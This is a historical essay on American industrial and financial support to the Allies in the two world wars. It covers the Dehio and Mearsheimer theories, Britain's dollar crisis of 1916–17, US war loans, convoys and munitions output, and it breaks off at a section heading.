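# American industrial mobilization as the outside reserve in the two world wars

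## What it means to call the United States an outside reserve

In August 1914 and in September 1939, Germany went to war with a coalition that included Britain and France. The United States stayed neutral both times. It had the world's largest economy and a small army, and an ocean separated it from the fighting. Over the next two or three years it sold Germany's enemies food, metals and munitions (weapons, ammunition, military vehicles, warships and aircraft) and helped them pay. It joined them in April 1917 and in December 1941, and Germany lost both wars.

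In a common reading, the two world wars follow the same pattern. A *would-be hegemon*, a state that tries to dominate all the other powers of its region, comes close to winning. Then a large economy that has stood aside commits itself and tips the balance. That economy is an *outside reserve*, a power that has not yet entered a war but whose resources, once committed, can change which side wins.

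This reading claims that Germany came close to winning and that American resources stopped it. Either claim could be false on its own. If Germany was never close to winning, American help shortened the wars without changing who won them. Even if it was close, something other than American resources may have stopped it, and for 1941–45 the obvious candidate is the Red Army.

### Dehio and the powers on the edge of Europe

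The German archivist and historian Ludwig Dehio published a classic version of the argument in 1948, as *Gleichgewicht oder Hegemonie* ("balance or hegemony"). The English edition, *The precarious balance* (Dehio, 1962), covers the four and a half centuries from Charles VIII's invasion of Italy to the end of the Second World War. Charles V, Philip II, Louis XIV and Napoleon each made a bid for supremacy over the continent, and Germany made two. A coalition formed against every bid and won each time. These victories need explaining, because each coalition faced the strongest state on the continent.

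In a passage that Majocchi (1988) quotes at length in *Ludwig Dehio*, Dehio attributes the coalitions' record to "new weights, taken from the fringes of Europe and from the world beyond". Maritime powers in the west brought in resources from overseas territories, and continental powers in the east, which came to mean Russia, brought in those of Eurasia. The would-be hegemon had little beyond the old continent to draw on. The outside powers grew with each struggle, until by 1945 the Soviet Union and the Anglo-American world dwarfed the states they had rescued.

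In an essay that Majocchi reprints, Dehio writes that the First World War was the first time Europe failed to master a threat of hegemony by its own efforts, and so drew America in. He thinks Washington acted for a reason of state, which was that a single power in control of Europe might threaten areas overseas. He thinks few Germans saw this after 1918, partly because Americans themselves soon attributed their entry to propaganda and a scramble for gain.

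This is suggestive, but far from evidence about any particular rescue. Dehio's series contains six bids for hegemony, he knew how each ended, and almost any power that enters late can count as a new weight. *Hegemonic war and grand strategy* (Zack, 2017) has since applied the theory to the Greek, Hellenistic and Italian Renaissance state systems. That adds cases, but ancient wars are a poor guide to the supply of steel and shells.

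A bigger difficulty is that Dehio's scheme has an outside power in the east as well as in the west. The Soviet Union and the United States both fought Germany between 1941 and 1945. In the First World War, the United States replaced Russia, entering in 1917, the same year that revolution began to take Russia out of the war. So a reader can accept everything Dehio wrote and still doubt that American resources in particular decided the Second World War.

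### Latent power and the offshore balancer

Political scientists call what an outsider holds in reserve *latent power*. In "Wealth and Power", a chapter of *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, Mearsheimer (2001) defines it as the social and economic resources, chiefly wealth and population, from which a state can build armed forces. Military power is the forces the state actually has.

John Mearsheimer measures latent power for the years 1816 to 1960 with an index that gives equal weight to iron and steel production and to energy consumption. The index tracks the wealth that a state can mobilize, which gross national product can misrepresent. Britain and Russia had similar gross national products through most of the nineteenth century, but Russia's came largely from peasants who ate much of what they grew, and the government could not turn that food into weapons.

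States convert latent power into military power at different rates, because they spend different shares of their wealth on arms and some spend it far better than others. By 1942, on Mearsheimer's figures, Germany had more than three times the economic strength of the Soviet Union, which had lost much of its industrial territory, but the Soviet Union built 24,446 tanks that year and Germany built 9,200. The United States was long the extreme case of a rich state that spent little on arms. It was wealthy enough by 1850 to be a great power, but it kept a tiny army because its neighbours were weak and European states could hardly project force across the Atlantic. Historians generally date its arrival as a great power to 1898.

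An *offshore balancer* leaves the powers of a distant region to check one another. It may send them aid, but it sends its own forces only if those powers cannot contain a would-be hegemon by themselves. Mearsheimer and Walt (2016) recommend this policy in *The Case for Offshore Balancing* and think the United States followed it for most of the twentieth century. They write that the country entered both world wars only after Germany seemed likely to dominate Europe, and that it emerged stronger from each war for having waited.

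That last point is true for the United States, but the same delay endangered the recipients. A country that waits until its friends are nearly beaten saves its own money and lives, but it risks arriving after they have lost.

The theory also explains why the United States had a stake in these wars better than it explains when the country entered them. Germany dominated western Europe from June 1940, when France fell, but the United States did not go to war until eighteen months later, after Japan had attacked it and Germany had declared war on it. Rosecrance (2011), in *War and Peace*, argues against Mearsheimer that states sometimes do not assert capabilities they clearly possess, because of alignments, democracy, ideology and economic ties. The Neutrality Acts, which Congress passed between 1935 and 1939 to limit foreign entanglements, are a fair example.

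Rearmament follows the theory more closely. Jaworski and Fishback (2014), in *World War II*, find that American attitudes to rearmament softened after the German victories of April to June 1940. President Roosevelt laid out a broad mobilization programme on 26 May, during the campaign in France.

### War potential and mobilized strength

*War potential* is what a country could produce for war if fully mobilized, not the forces and weapons it already has. The best-known figures for the eve of the Second World War are estimates for 1937 that the historian Paul Kennedy reprinted in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987). The Saipan Tribune's *Economies of Japan, US before and during WWII* quotes them with an American share of 41 per cent and a total of 90.5 per cent for the seven powers. The American share should be about 42 per cent, because the seven shares add up to 90.5 only if it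 is 41.7.

The right-hand column below gives the economist Raymond Goldsmith's estimates of what five of these countries were actually producing.

| Country | Share of world war potential, 1937 (%) | Average yearly output of combat munitions, 1935–39 ($ billion, 1944 prices) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 41.7 | 0.3 |
| Germany | 14.4 | 2.4 |
| Soviet Union | 14.0 | 1.6 |
| Britain | 10.2 | 0.5 |
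| France | 4.2 | – |
| Japan | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| Italy | 2.5 | – |

The United States had nearly three times Germany's potential, but its munitions output was an eighth of Germany's. Japan had a twelfth of the American potential but was making more arms than the United States.

The table also shows Britain and France together at 14.4 per cent, exactly the German share. By this measure, the western war of 1939–40 was an even match, and either of the large powers outside it could have tipped the balance. The margin was also thin before the First World War. Britain and France together had 19.7 per cent of world manufacturing output in 1913 and Germany had 14.8 per cent, according to Kennedy's figures as copied in kwharbaugh's *Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (2005). Russia added to the first total and Austria-Hungary to the second. According to a 1927 League of Nations survey, the United States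 produced half of the world's machinery in 1913.

American forces in 1939 did not reflect the country's industrial potential. *Industrial Mobilization*, a history of the American war economy, counts fewer than 200,000 men in the Army, 125,202 in the Navy and fewer than 20,000 in the Marine Corps. Troops on manoeuvres used broomsticks in place of rifles and trucks in place of tanks.

A German officer who counted only existing forces could easily have ranked the United States low. In February 1939, the United Press Association's *Relative Strengths* relayed an estimate by the German military publication *Deutsche Wehr* that credited the United States with 3,700 military aircraft, fewer than Russia (9,000), Britain (6,000), France (5,000) or Italy (4,000).

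Others did see the reserve but could not put a firm number on it. The Naval War College's *Potential Economic Strength and Weakness of the United States for War* (1938) studied it for American officers. Time's *Europe War Machines*, a pre-war count of the two European camps, estimated that a new American expeditionary force would bring the Allies another 27 to 62 divisions.

Kennedy (1987), in *The Offstage Superpowers*, a part of the same book, warns that war-potential figures do not reflect morale, the quality of armed forces, or geography. They also leave out *lead time*, the delay between the decision to produce a weapon and its arrival in useful numbers. On Jaworski and Fishback's figures, American war spending took four years to rise from $3.6 billion in 1940 to $93.4 billion in 1944, even with millions of unemployed workers to draw on at the start. A country under attack might therefore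 have to wait years for the American share of war potential, 41.7 per cent, to be turned into weapons.

### When is outside help decisive?

Outside help is *decisive* if the outcome would more likely than not have differed without it. This judgment is a counterfactual, a reasoned estimate of what would have happened if one thing had been different.

Decisive help need not be *sufficient*, that is, enough to win by itself. American wheat and shells could not have held the Western Front in 1917 without French and British armies to use them. Decisive help also need not be *the largest contribution*. If an army produces nine-tenths of the fuel it must have and can get the last tenth only from abroad, that tenth is decisive. Conversely, enormous shipments are not decisive if the coalition receiving them would have won anyway.

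The Soviet Union did most of the fighting against Germany, but several things can be decisive in the same war, so its share of the fighting does not establish whether American supplies were indispensable.

It also matters which outcome is in question. Without American help, the Allies of 1917 might have lost, made a compromise peace, or still won but a year or two later.

*The Concept of Economic Potential for War* points out that the fortunes of the Second World War were closely associated with the changing ratio of munitions output between the two sides. *Book review rise and fall of the great powers* describes the weakest form of Kennedy's thesis as the rule that productive balances determine the outcome of conventional wars. The association between output and outcome is real, but production totals cannot separate the effect of American output from the effects of Soviet output or German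 mistakes in the same months.

Mearsheimer is more cautious about the general rule. He argues that resources raise the odds of winning, especially in long wars of attrition, but do not guarantee victory. In 1940, for example, the Germans used better strategy to beat British and French armies of roughly their own size. An outsider's wealth therefore matters most if the recipient can first avoid a quick defeat.

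Three questions follow for each case.

1. *How near was the recipient to collapse?* The best evidence is what it had left: foreign currency, food, shells, trained men. Statements by its ministers are weaker evidence, since a government that is asking for a loan has every reason to sound desperate.
2. *What arrived, and when?* Orders, promises and appropriations do not count until ships unload. Goods that land after the danger has passed may bring victory closer, but they cannot have prevented the defeat.
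3. *What could have replaced it?* A country cut off from American supplies would not have carried on unchanged until it fell. It could have bought elsewhere, rationed harder, sent soldiers back to the factories or called off an offensive. Each of these has a cost, and the argument is usually over whether the country could have borne it.

### Neutrality, supply and entry

The United States was neutral for 32 months of the First World War and 27 months of the Second. In both wars, it supplied one side well before it fought.

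| | First World War | Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| War begins in Europe | August 1914 | September 1939 |
| Terms of sale to belligerents | Private firms sell freely; the British blockade keeps most goods from Germany | Arms embargo at first; from November 1939 *cash and carry*: buyers pay at once and ship the arms themselves |
| American credit | Large private loans from 1915; government loans from April 1917 | *Lend-Lease*, supply without payment in advance, from March 1941 |
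| Conscription | May 1917 | September 1940 |
| Immediate cause of entry | German submarine campaign, from February 1917 | Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, 7 December 1941; German declaration of war, 11 December |
| Entry against Germany | 6 April 1917 | 11 December 1941 |
| Large American armies fighting in France | Summer 1918 | Summer 1944 |
| War ends in Europe | November 1918 | May 1945 |

The columns differ most in the row on credit. The American government took over the cost of supply nine months before it entered the Second World War, but only on entry in the First, and until then Britain and France had to find the dollars themselves.

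## Allied buying in America and the dollar crisis of 1916–17

Because of the British blockade, America's new war trade went mostly to Britain, France and their allies. British imports from the United States rose from £138.6 million in 1914 to £291.8 million in 1916, according to Horn's *War Finance (Great Britain and Ireland)* (2016). British exports to the United States in 1916 came to only £64.5 million, less than a quarter of that. These figures exclude French, Russian and Italian purchases in America, which Britain was increasingly paying for.

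### Morgan's as purchasing agent

At first, the War Office, the Admiralty and the Chancellor of the Exchequer (finance minister), David Lloyd George, competed with one another and with Britain's allies for American contracts. Lloyd George cared more about munitions than about finance. He once nearly bid against the War Office for the same contract, as Daniel Larsen recounts in *The First Year of War*, a chapter of *Plotting for Peace* (2021).

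In December 1914, Henry Davison, a partner in the New York bank J.P. Morgan & Co., proposed that the Allies place all their orders through one agent so that they would stop driving up the prices they paid. The British Army Council and the Admiralty signed a contract with the bank in January 1915, and the French government made a similar agreement that spring. President Woodrow Wilson quietly told J.P. Morgan Jr. that he approved of action "in furtherance of trade".

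The bank set up an Export Department and hired Edward Stettinius, the president of the Diamond Match Company, to run it. At its busiest the department bought, insured and shipped up to $10 million of goods a day, from corned beef to locomotives. Kathryn Kemp, in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online, puts its purchases at $3 billion, about half of all that the Allies bought in the United States while it was neutral. The bank's commission of 1 per cent came to $30 million. When American factories could not keep up with the orders, Stettinius called for new ones. The bank and the British government advanced money to firms that agreed to expand, so Allied money was enlarging American industry well before the American army needed it.

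Historians know only roughly how much the Allies spent in America, and they know less about what share of each kind of supply came from there. Kathleen Burk's *The Diplomacy of Finance* (1979) cites the economist John Maynard Keynes, then at the Treasury, complaining that almost no figures existed for estimating British spending in America before October 1915. In November 1916 the Board of Trade gave ministers a note on British dependence on America for food, military needs and industrial raw materials, according to Mental Floss, a popular history site that draws on the cabinet papers of that autumn. Britain could look for wheat and meat in Argentina, but cotton and oil were harder to replace because it grew no cotton and had almost no oil of its own.

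### Why Britain held the pound at $4.76

American suppliers wanted dollars, and Britain had to get them with pounds, gold or credit.

Before the war the exchange rate between the pound and the dollar hardly moved, because each could be exchanged for a fixed weight of gold. A dollar bought about 23 grains and a pound about 113, which made the pound worth $4.86½. If the market offered much less, a trader could turn his pounds into gold, ship the gold to New York and exchange it there for dollars at the full rate. Shipping cost a few cents per pound sterling, so the rate could fall by about that much before this became worthwhile.

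By early 1915 British war orders had pushed the pound down to about $4.80. Under the gold standard, even this five-cent fall, which would seem trivial today, was a sign that Britain did not have enough dollars to pay its bills.

According to the Bank of England's own history of its wartime work, the Bank asked Morgan's in February 1915 to buy sterling quietly in New York, and by late July Morgan's had bought $105.7 million worth. Then the Bank and the Treasury disagreed over who should bear the losses. The Bank stopped its support in mid-August, and the pound immediately fell sharply. In November the new Chancellor, Reginald McKenna, handed the problem to a small group of bankers, the London Exchange Committee, and gave them the use of the government's gold, its foreign securities and the proceeds of its American loans. The committee raised the rate to just over $4.76, the rate at which it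 believed shipping gold out of Britain became profitable. From then until March 1919, Morgan's bought every pound offered at that price.

Britain held the rate mainly to protect its access to credit, since Americans would be slower to lend to Britain, or to leave money on deposit in London, if they expected the pound to lose value. Britain and the United States stayed on gold to make borrowing easier, as another article in 1914-1918-Online explains, while France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary left it. Horn adds that British governments wanted London to remain the world's financial centre after the war.

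The drawback was that Britain's commitment had no limit. Britain had to find dollars for its shells and wheat, and also for any holder of pounds who lost confidence in the currency.

### Gold, securities and loans

Britain had three ways to raise the money, and it used all three.

The Allies drew first on their gold. Before the war the Bank of England had only about £40 million in reserve, while France had about £140 million. The Treasury therefore demanded gold from Britain's allies in return for British credit, and during the war France sent £112.6 million and Russia £68 million. Both disliked the arrangement and suspected that the British wanted the gold to prop up London's position.

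British investors also had large holdings of American bonds and shares, which the Treasury could buy or borrow and then sell in New York, though it did not know how large these holdings were. The Bank of England began buying on the open market in its own name to hide what the government was doing. The Prudential Insurance Company gave up more than £8 million of securities, and four Carnegie trusts in Scotland gave up nearly £5 million of United States Steel bonds. Cruisers carried the first seven consignments across the Atlantic uninsured. Until 1917 owners gave up their securities voluntarily, in return for various inducements. *A Private Bank at War* (Horn, 2000) notes that too few came forward, and that early that year the Treasury compelled owners to give up their securities.

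Borrowing had to cover the rest. In October 1915 Britain and France jointly offered American investors $500 million of five-year bonds, backed only by the two governments' promise to pay. Morgan's and its partners had trouble finding buyers. After that, American investors wanted collateral, and Britain had to pledge securities each time when it borrowed $250 million in September 1916, $300 million in November and $250 million in February 1917. The February issue ran for only one or two years.

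Borrowing drew on the same stock of bonds as selling did, because the loans required collateral. Once Britain had pledged a bond for a loan, it could no longer sell that bond.

British spending in the United States, including the cost of supporting the pound, rose from £44 million a month between May and September 1916 to £61 million a month between October 1916 and March 1917, according to approximate figures from Keynes that Burk reports. The later rate was £2 million a day, about a third of all British government spending that year. Spending rose partly because France was running out of its own means. Direct British credits to France increased from £20 million in the financial year 1915–16 to £243 million in 1916–17.

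### The Treasury's warnings of October 1916

In October 1916 Keynes and McKenna warned the cabinet that Britain was relying increasingly on American loans. By Keynes's figures, loans had recently covered two-fifths of British spending in the United States, and gold and securities had covered most of the rest. Britain's gold and securities were running down, so loans would have to cover five-sixths of the spending in the months ahead. McKenna wrote that if nothing changed, by the following June or earlier the American President would be able, if he wished, to "dictate his own terms to us".

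Over the next six months, Britain found it hard to borrow five-sixths of what it spent in America, the proportion Keynes thought necessary. At £61 million a month, it spent about $1.74 billion there between October and March, so it needed to borrow about $1.45 billion to meet his proportion. The public loans of November and February raised $550 million at face value, and by the spring Britain had also run up an overdraft of $398.5 million with Morgan's. The remaining $500 million or so had to come from smaller lenders or from the gold and securities that Keynes wanted to preserve.

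McKenna had long argued that Britain could not pay for its own imports, finance its allies and equip a mass army all at once. Lloyd George, who had handled the financial panic of August 1914, did not believe him and said that people had expressed the same fears then. The Chief of the Imperial General Staff, the army's senior officer, was equally dismissive.

The comparison was poor because Britain had become a debtor by 1916. In August 1914 the rest of the world owed money to London and was desperate for sterling to repay it, so the pound rose above five dollars.

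### The Federal Reserve Board's warning

For the winter, Morgan's proposed that Britain sell short-term Treasury bills in New York and replace them with new ones as they fell due. The London Exchange Committee disliked the idea because lenders could refuse to renew the bills at any time. It told the Treasury that the bills would place the country "financially very much in the hands of the United States". It also expected Americans to withdraw deposits from London to buy the bills, in which case Britain would gain fewer dollars than it seemed to.

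On 27 November 1916 the Federal Reserve Board, which oversaw the new American central banking system, cautioned American banks against locking up their funds in foreign government debt and warned private investors against it too. The statement stopped the Treasury bill offering and made people doubt British credit in general.

The pound was already under growing pressure. In November the committee's agents bought more than five times as much sterling as in July. After the statement, holders of pounds hurried to change them into dollars while they could still get $4.76. Burk gives figures of $17 million, $8 million and $4 million, which seem to be the cost of holding the rate on particular days afterwards. If so, holding it on the worst day cost nearly twice Britain's normal total daily spending in America.

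The Bank of England's history calls this the most critical period of the war for the American exchange. Ministers discussed whether to stop supporting the pound and decided to hold it. They also agreed to ask France and Italy to send more gold and cut their American contracts drastically. Then H.H. Asquith's government fell. For some days nobody in office would take responsibility for sending the telegrams, so the bankers on the committee sent them. In early December they told the Chancellor that without immediate measures "nothing but disaster can result". On 15 December they asked the Food Controller to reduce imports because the country was struggling to pay for them.

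Horn writes that the Board issued the warning at Wilson's behest, and that Wilson hoped a shortage of money would make the Allies accept his mediation. Kemp is more cautious and attributes this account of Wilson's motive to speculation by the historian Ron Chernow. The account fits well with Wilson's request in December that all the belligerents state their peace terms. Kernek thinks the best chances of a negotiated peace lay with Wilson, but writes that the Allies found the request all the more provocative because the German Chancellor had just proposed talks of his own.

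Wilson wanted a settlement that he had helped to shape, and Allied debt gave him influence over one side. He does not seem to have wanted Germany to win. He still saw the debt as a source of influence after the United States had joined the war. In July 1917 he wrote to his adviser Edward House that Britain and France did not share American views about peace, but that by the end of the war they would be "financially in our hands".

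### How many weeks were left?

At $4.76 to the pound, £61 million a month is about $290 million, or $67 million a week. The table shows how long various sums would have lasted at that rate.

| Source of dollars | Amount ($ million) | Weeks of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Anglo-French loan, October 1915 | 500 | 7.5 |
| Loans of November 1916 | 300 | 4.5 |
| Loans of February 1917 | 250 | 3.7 |
| Overdraft with Morgan's, spring 1917 | 398.5 | 5.9 |
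| All gold received from France during the war | 548 | 8.2 |
| All American securities that the Treasury bought or borrowed, 1915–19 | 1,423 | 21 |

The loans of February 1917 thus covered less than four weeks of spending. By March the Exchange Committee had concluded that another bond issue was impossible, and it dropped its objection to Treasury bills because it had no other option.

It is uncertain how much gold and how many unpledged securities Britain still had in April 1917. Each $100 million would have covered ten days of spending. Suppose, for illustration, that $500 million remained. It would have lasted seven and a half weeks if Morgan's let the overdraft stand, but only a week and a half if the bank demanded repayment. With $1 billion, Britain would have had fifteen weeks if the overdraft stood and nine if it had to be repaid. Counting from the American declaration of war on 6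 April, the money would have run out between the middle of April and late July, a range that includes McKenna's date of June.

All of this assumes that Britain went on spending $67 million a week. Whether it had to is the main point in dispute.

### Could the Allies have fought on with less?

Larsen argues that by 1917 the Allied war effort depended entirely on Wilson. Britain had used up its reserves in the United States and could not count on the New York markets for rescue. Some ministers believed this at the time. Larsen argues that Asquith and his supporters secretly worked for a peace conference under Wilson, while a rival faction resisted.

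If this is right, large new American orders would have stopped by about the summer of 1917. The spring offensives would have gone ahead, since the shells for them were already in France. The shortage would have started to have an effect in the second half of the year, probably first in France and Italy, which depended on British money for their American purchases. The most likely result would have been a compromise peace on terms that Wilson influenced, with the armies still in the field. The financial figures alone are not enough to conclude that Germany would have won.

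The opposing view is that a government short of dollars will change its behaviour before it runs out. Britain could have cut its orders, rationed food more strictly, called off offensives and stopped supporting the pound. Ending that support would have saved all the dollars Britain was spending to buy unwanted sterling. France and Germany were both fighting without the gold standard, and in June 1917, when the United States was already an ally, British officials were considering whether to let the pound fall.

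American sellers and lenders also had reason to keep the Allies solvent. Farmers worried that without credit the Allies could not buy their grain, meat and cotton, and Davison said of American prosperity that "we must finance it". A bank that Britain owed nearly $400 million on an overdraft would have been reluctant to push the country into default.

On this view, Britain would have stayed in the war in 1917 but mostly on the defensive, without the resources for a long summer offensive in Flanders. The war would have lasted longer, and civilians would have eaten worse.

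This is plausible for a moderate cut, but much less so if American credit had stopped altogether. British exports to the United States in 1917 earned about £5 million a month, a twelfth of what Britain was spending there. Shipping, insurance and trade through third countries would have added something. But a cheaper pound would not have closed a gap of that size, since British factories were busy with war work and had little more to sell. Britain also had to pay suppliers in other countries. The Exchange Committee considered a loan from Argentina in the autumn of 1916 but dropped the idea because Argentina was itself a borrower.

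Britain could have saved the most by no longer paying for its allies. Even if France had spent all its British credits in America, which it did not, ending those credits would have cut Britain's American bill by only a third. It would also have been a large military risk, because the French army suffered widespread mutinies in the spring of 1917 and Britain could hardly have held the Western Front without French troops.

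Horn takes a position between the two views. He writes that France had exhausted its resources, and that Britain could perhaps have kept paying for itself but could not have kept paying for its allies for long. Later events support him. Keynes reports in *Essays in persuasion* that after the United States entered the war, Britain borrowed £850 million from the American government and lent its allies £750 million. He concludes that the American loans had really financed Britain's allies.

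Horn's judgement seems the best supported. American supply on the 1916 scale would probably have ended within a few months at most unless Wilson had let Britain borrow. The coalition's ability to attack, and perhaps French endurance, was in danger, but Britain was not about to collapse. American credit was therefore more likely decisive for an Allied victory than for British survival.

The German submarine campaign brought the United States into the war before the Allies ran out of dollars, and the American Treasury at once opened large credits to Britain.

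## What the United States supplied as a belligerent in 1917–18

The American Treasury could lend within days of the declaration of war, but the army had almost nothing to send. In April 1917 it had about 200,000 men and 55 serviceable airplanes. *The War with Germany* (Ayres, 1919) reports that a scientific committee judged 51 of the airplanes obsolete and the other 4 obsolescent. The book, an official summary by the head of the statistics branch of the army's General Staff, also shows how few American weapons reached the front.

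### Loans to the Allies

On 24 April 1917 Congress authorized $3 billion of loans to governments fighting Germany. The Treasury planned to raise the money by selling Liberty bonds to the American public. According to *War borrowing*, Britain needed dollars so urgently that the Treasury offered its first short-term certificates on 21 April, before the act became law.

The table shows the running total of credits the Treasury had agreed to. The 1917 figures come from State Department records, including *The Acting Secretary of the Treasury (Crosby) to the Secretary of State* (1917). The 1918 figures come from *The Assistant Secretary of the Treasury (Leffingwell) to the Secretary of State* (1918) and two Senate Finance Committee reports, the *Third Liberty Bond Bill Report* and the *Fourth Liberty Bond Authorization Report*.

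| Credits agreed to date ($ million) | Britain | France | Italy | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early July 1917 | 685 | 310 | 160 | 100 |
| Early August 1917 | 955 | 530 | 160 | 100 |
| 20 October 1917 | 1,345 | 770 | 255 | 325 |
| 3 January 1918 | 2,045 | 1,285 | 500 | 325 |
| 26 March 1918 | 2,520 | 1,440 | 550 | – |
| 26 June 1918 | 3,170 | 1,685 | – | – |

Cash advances lagged slightly behind the credits. By January 1918 Britain had received $1,860 million, but Russia had drawn only $188 million when the Bolshevik revolution ended its part in the war. The Treasury had advanced $7.1 billion to all the Allies by mid-November 1918 and lent another $2.4 billion afterwards, according to figures from the Treasury official Albert Rathbone in Taussig's *International trade*.

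Taussig points out that in these transactions Americans were in effect buying from Americans. Buyers of Liberty bonds supplied the money, and Allied governments used it to buy goods from American farmers and manufacturers.

### The sterling crisis of summer 1917

In the first months the loans did not cover Britain's American bills. In June 1917 Britain received $150 million from the American government, according to a British message in the State Department records. It had to add $125 million in gold and $10 million from selling securities, and on 28 June it authorized another $25 million in gold. American banks were withdrawing their deposits from London, which raised the cost of supporting the pound.

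The British warned Washington that they had no means left to pay for their American purchases. William McAdoo replied, in *The Secretary of the Treasury (McAdoo) to the Secretary of State*, that he had not known of the danger and that Britain had not given him enough information to judge it. The two governments were also quarrelling about Britain's overdraft with Morgan's. British officials believed that McAdoo had agreed in April to repay it from the first American loans, but McAdoo denied having agreed to this.

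McAdoo had difficulties of his own. Most of the year's income tax payments had come in by late June, and the Treasury had to find $266 million between 24 July and 14 August to redeem its certificates, according to *War borrowing*.

On 20 July the American ambassador in London reported that the financial situation had caused more fear and depression than anything since the war began (Page, 1917, *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Page) to the Secretary of State*). In a second telegram he forwarded a memorandum by the new Chancellor, Andrew Bonar Law. Britain had spent $1,131 million in New York between 1 April and 14 July, about $75 million a week. American government loans had covered $685 million, and Britain had raised $304 million from gold and securities. It had $150 million of American securities left. It also held about £140 million of gold, but most of that backed the banking system,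 and Bonar Law thought Britain could part with very little. He wrote that without full American support the alliance's finances would collapse in a matter "not of months but of days".

Bonar Law's figures are a better guide than his prediction to what Britain had left when the United States entered the war. The gold and securities it used between then and mid-July, plus the securities it still held, come to about $450 million, or six weeks' spending.

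The figures also support Horn's judgement that Britain could not go on paying for its allies. From April to mid-July it lent them £194 million, more than it received from the United States and more than twice what the United States lent those allies directly.

McAdoo kept lending, although he never accepted that the United States should pay for everything. The Chancellor explained in the State Department's *The British Embassy to the Department of State* (1917) that by 2 August only dollars from the American government supported the pound, and that the other Allied currencies depended on the pound. Britain's credits had risen by $270 million in about a month. The worst of the crisis passed, but the other Allies kept asking for more. McAdoo reported in *William G. McAdoo to Woodrow Wilson* that Italy wanted $100 million for October, after $40 million in July, and that the Italians spoke of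 defaulting on an earlier loan. Bonar Law told Parliament that Britain still lent its allies another £505 million in the financial year 1917–18 (Hansard, 1918).

### Submarines, ships and food

Dollars helped the Allies only if the goods they bought arrived. In April 1917 German submarines sank about 860,000 tons of shipping, more than in any other month of the war. By a common estimate, a quarter of the ocean-going ships that left British ports that month did not return. Admiral John Jellicoe, the head of the Royal Navy, told the American Admiral William Sims that Britain could not continue the war if such losses went on.

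In *Walter Hines Page to Woodrow Wilson*, the ambassador called the submarine situation "as serious as the financial" and thought the Germans were winning quickly. He complained that the British hid their losses and mistakes until they were close to disaster.

The remedy was the *convoy*, a group of merchant ships sailing together with an escort of warships. A group of thirty ships is hardly easier to find in the ocean than one, so most submarines found nothing. A submarine that did find a convoy had to attack close to its escorts. The Admiralty had resisted the idea, partly because it thought it had too few destroyers. A trial convoy left Gibraltar on 10 May and another left Hampton Roads, in Virginia, two weeks later. Over the summer the navy extended the system to most Atlantic traffic. In the first half of 1918 submarines sank about 300,000 tons a month.

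Six American destroyers reached Ireland on 4 May 1917, and about three dozen were in European waters by the end of August. They arrived when escorts were scarcest. But Britain had far more destroyers, many of which it kept with its battle fleet, and it could have taken the risk of releasing some of them. American entry made it easier to start convoys early, but Britain would probably have adopted them anyway.

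American merchant ships made less difference to the Allies in 1917. The American army's transport fleet grew from 94,000 deadweight tons (the weight that ships can carry) on 1 July 1917 to more than three million by the end of 1918. But it mostly carried the army's own supplies, and the first large additions were German ships that the government had seized in American ports. Dutch, Scandinavian and Japanese vessels followed. The Emergency Fleet Corporation, the government's shipbuilding agency, eventually gave the army nearly a million tons of new ships, according to Ayres. Its largest yard, Hog Island near Philadelphia, delivered its first ship in December 1918, after the war ended.

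The United States could send more food without building new factories. Herbert Hoover, who ran the wartime Food Administration, reported to Wilson in July 1918 that grain shipments to the Allies had risen from about 260 million bushels in the year before the 1917 harvest to about 340 million in the year after it. The wheat crop had been poor, so much of the increase came from Americans eating less wheat.

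Britain had other sources of wheat, such as Australia, but the voyage there took much longer than a North Atlantic crossing, so each ship on that route brought home less food in a year. By sinking merchant ships, the submarine campaign therefore made American food harder to replace. Britain could have tightened its rationing further, but France and Italy also depended on imported grain, and Britain was buying wheat for them in America.

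### An army with French guns

The weapons programme was far larger than anything the Army had planned before the war, and it started almost from nothing. In July 1917 the government set up the War Industries Board to decide which orders factories should fill first, allocate scarce materials such as steel and negotiate prices. The board had little authority at first, and the Army and Navy continued to place their own contracts. That winter, congested railways and a coal shortage stopped many eastern factories. In March 1918, only eight months before the armistice, Wilson gave the board much wider powers under the financier Bernard Baruch.

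Ayres's figures show how much of the equipment American forces used in France came from American factories.

| | Total | American-made |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery pieces received by 11 November 1918 | 3,499 | 477 |
| Artillery rounds fired, including training | 8,116,000 | 208,327 |
| Airplanes sent to the zone of advance | 2,698 | 667 |

In battle, American troops used only 130 American-made guns and fired only 8,400 American-made rounds. The first American-built airplanes went into action on 10 August 1918. American factories had completed 64 light tanks by the armistice, so the army fought with 227 French ones.

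Ayres explains the shortage of guns by comparing the output needed to equip the army with the output needed to keep it supplied. The initial plan was for 42 divisions, each with 50 light field guns, or 2,100 in all. Repairs, replacements and guns in transit raised the requirement to about 3,200. To equip the army in a reasonable time, factories would have had to make 300 or 400 guns a month, but after that they would need to make only about 100 a month. A country that enters a war without stocks must therefore build several times the factory capacity it will need later.

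The Army needed more of almost everything because of the distance to France. A wool coat lasted about three months at the front, so for every coat in use the Army wanted another in store in France, another on the way and another in the United States, which meant eight million coats for two million men.

The Army decided in June 1917 to keep its existing guns for training and to buy French and British guns for use in France. It sent steel, copper and other materials in return. Meanwhile, American factories had to adapt their designs to French ammunition. They did not manage to coordinate production of the different parts until about the end of the war, and hundreds of nearly finished guns lacked only a single component. By April 1919 American factories had completed more than 3,000 artillery units, as many as the Army had bought from France and Britain during the war.

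Aircraft had the same trouble. Engineers had to redesign European models to take American engines, because European factories could not make enough engines even for the Allies. The redesign worked for the De Havilland-4, a British observation plane and bomber, and American factories had made 3,227 of them by the armistice, but it made the Bristol fighter too heavy to be safe.

In the first 20 months after each country entered the war, the United States produced fewer light guns than Britain but more heavy guns and more shells, so incompetence does not fully explain the American record. Britain had French and Russian armies to hold the enemy while it built up its output, and the United States had the same advantage, with more allies already armed.

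American production was quickest where the Allies had already paid for factories. Several plants were just finishing large orders for British Enfield rifles, and they made nearly 2.3 million rifles of a modified design for the American army by November 1918. Smokeless powder, which propels bullets and shells, was even more important. Between April 1917 and the armistice the United States produced 632 million pounds of it, some in plants the British had financed. This was about as much as Britain and France produced combined. American powder met about half of Britain's needs in 1917 and over a third of France's in 1918.

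American industry helped the Allies well before the American army had its own weapons. American powder and metals went into French and British weapons, some of which went to American soldiers. The United States could not have armed the American divisions by itself in 1918, and France could hardly have armed them without American materials.

### Two million soldiers

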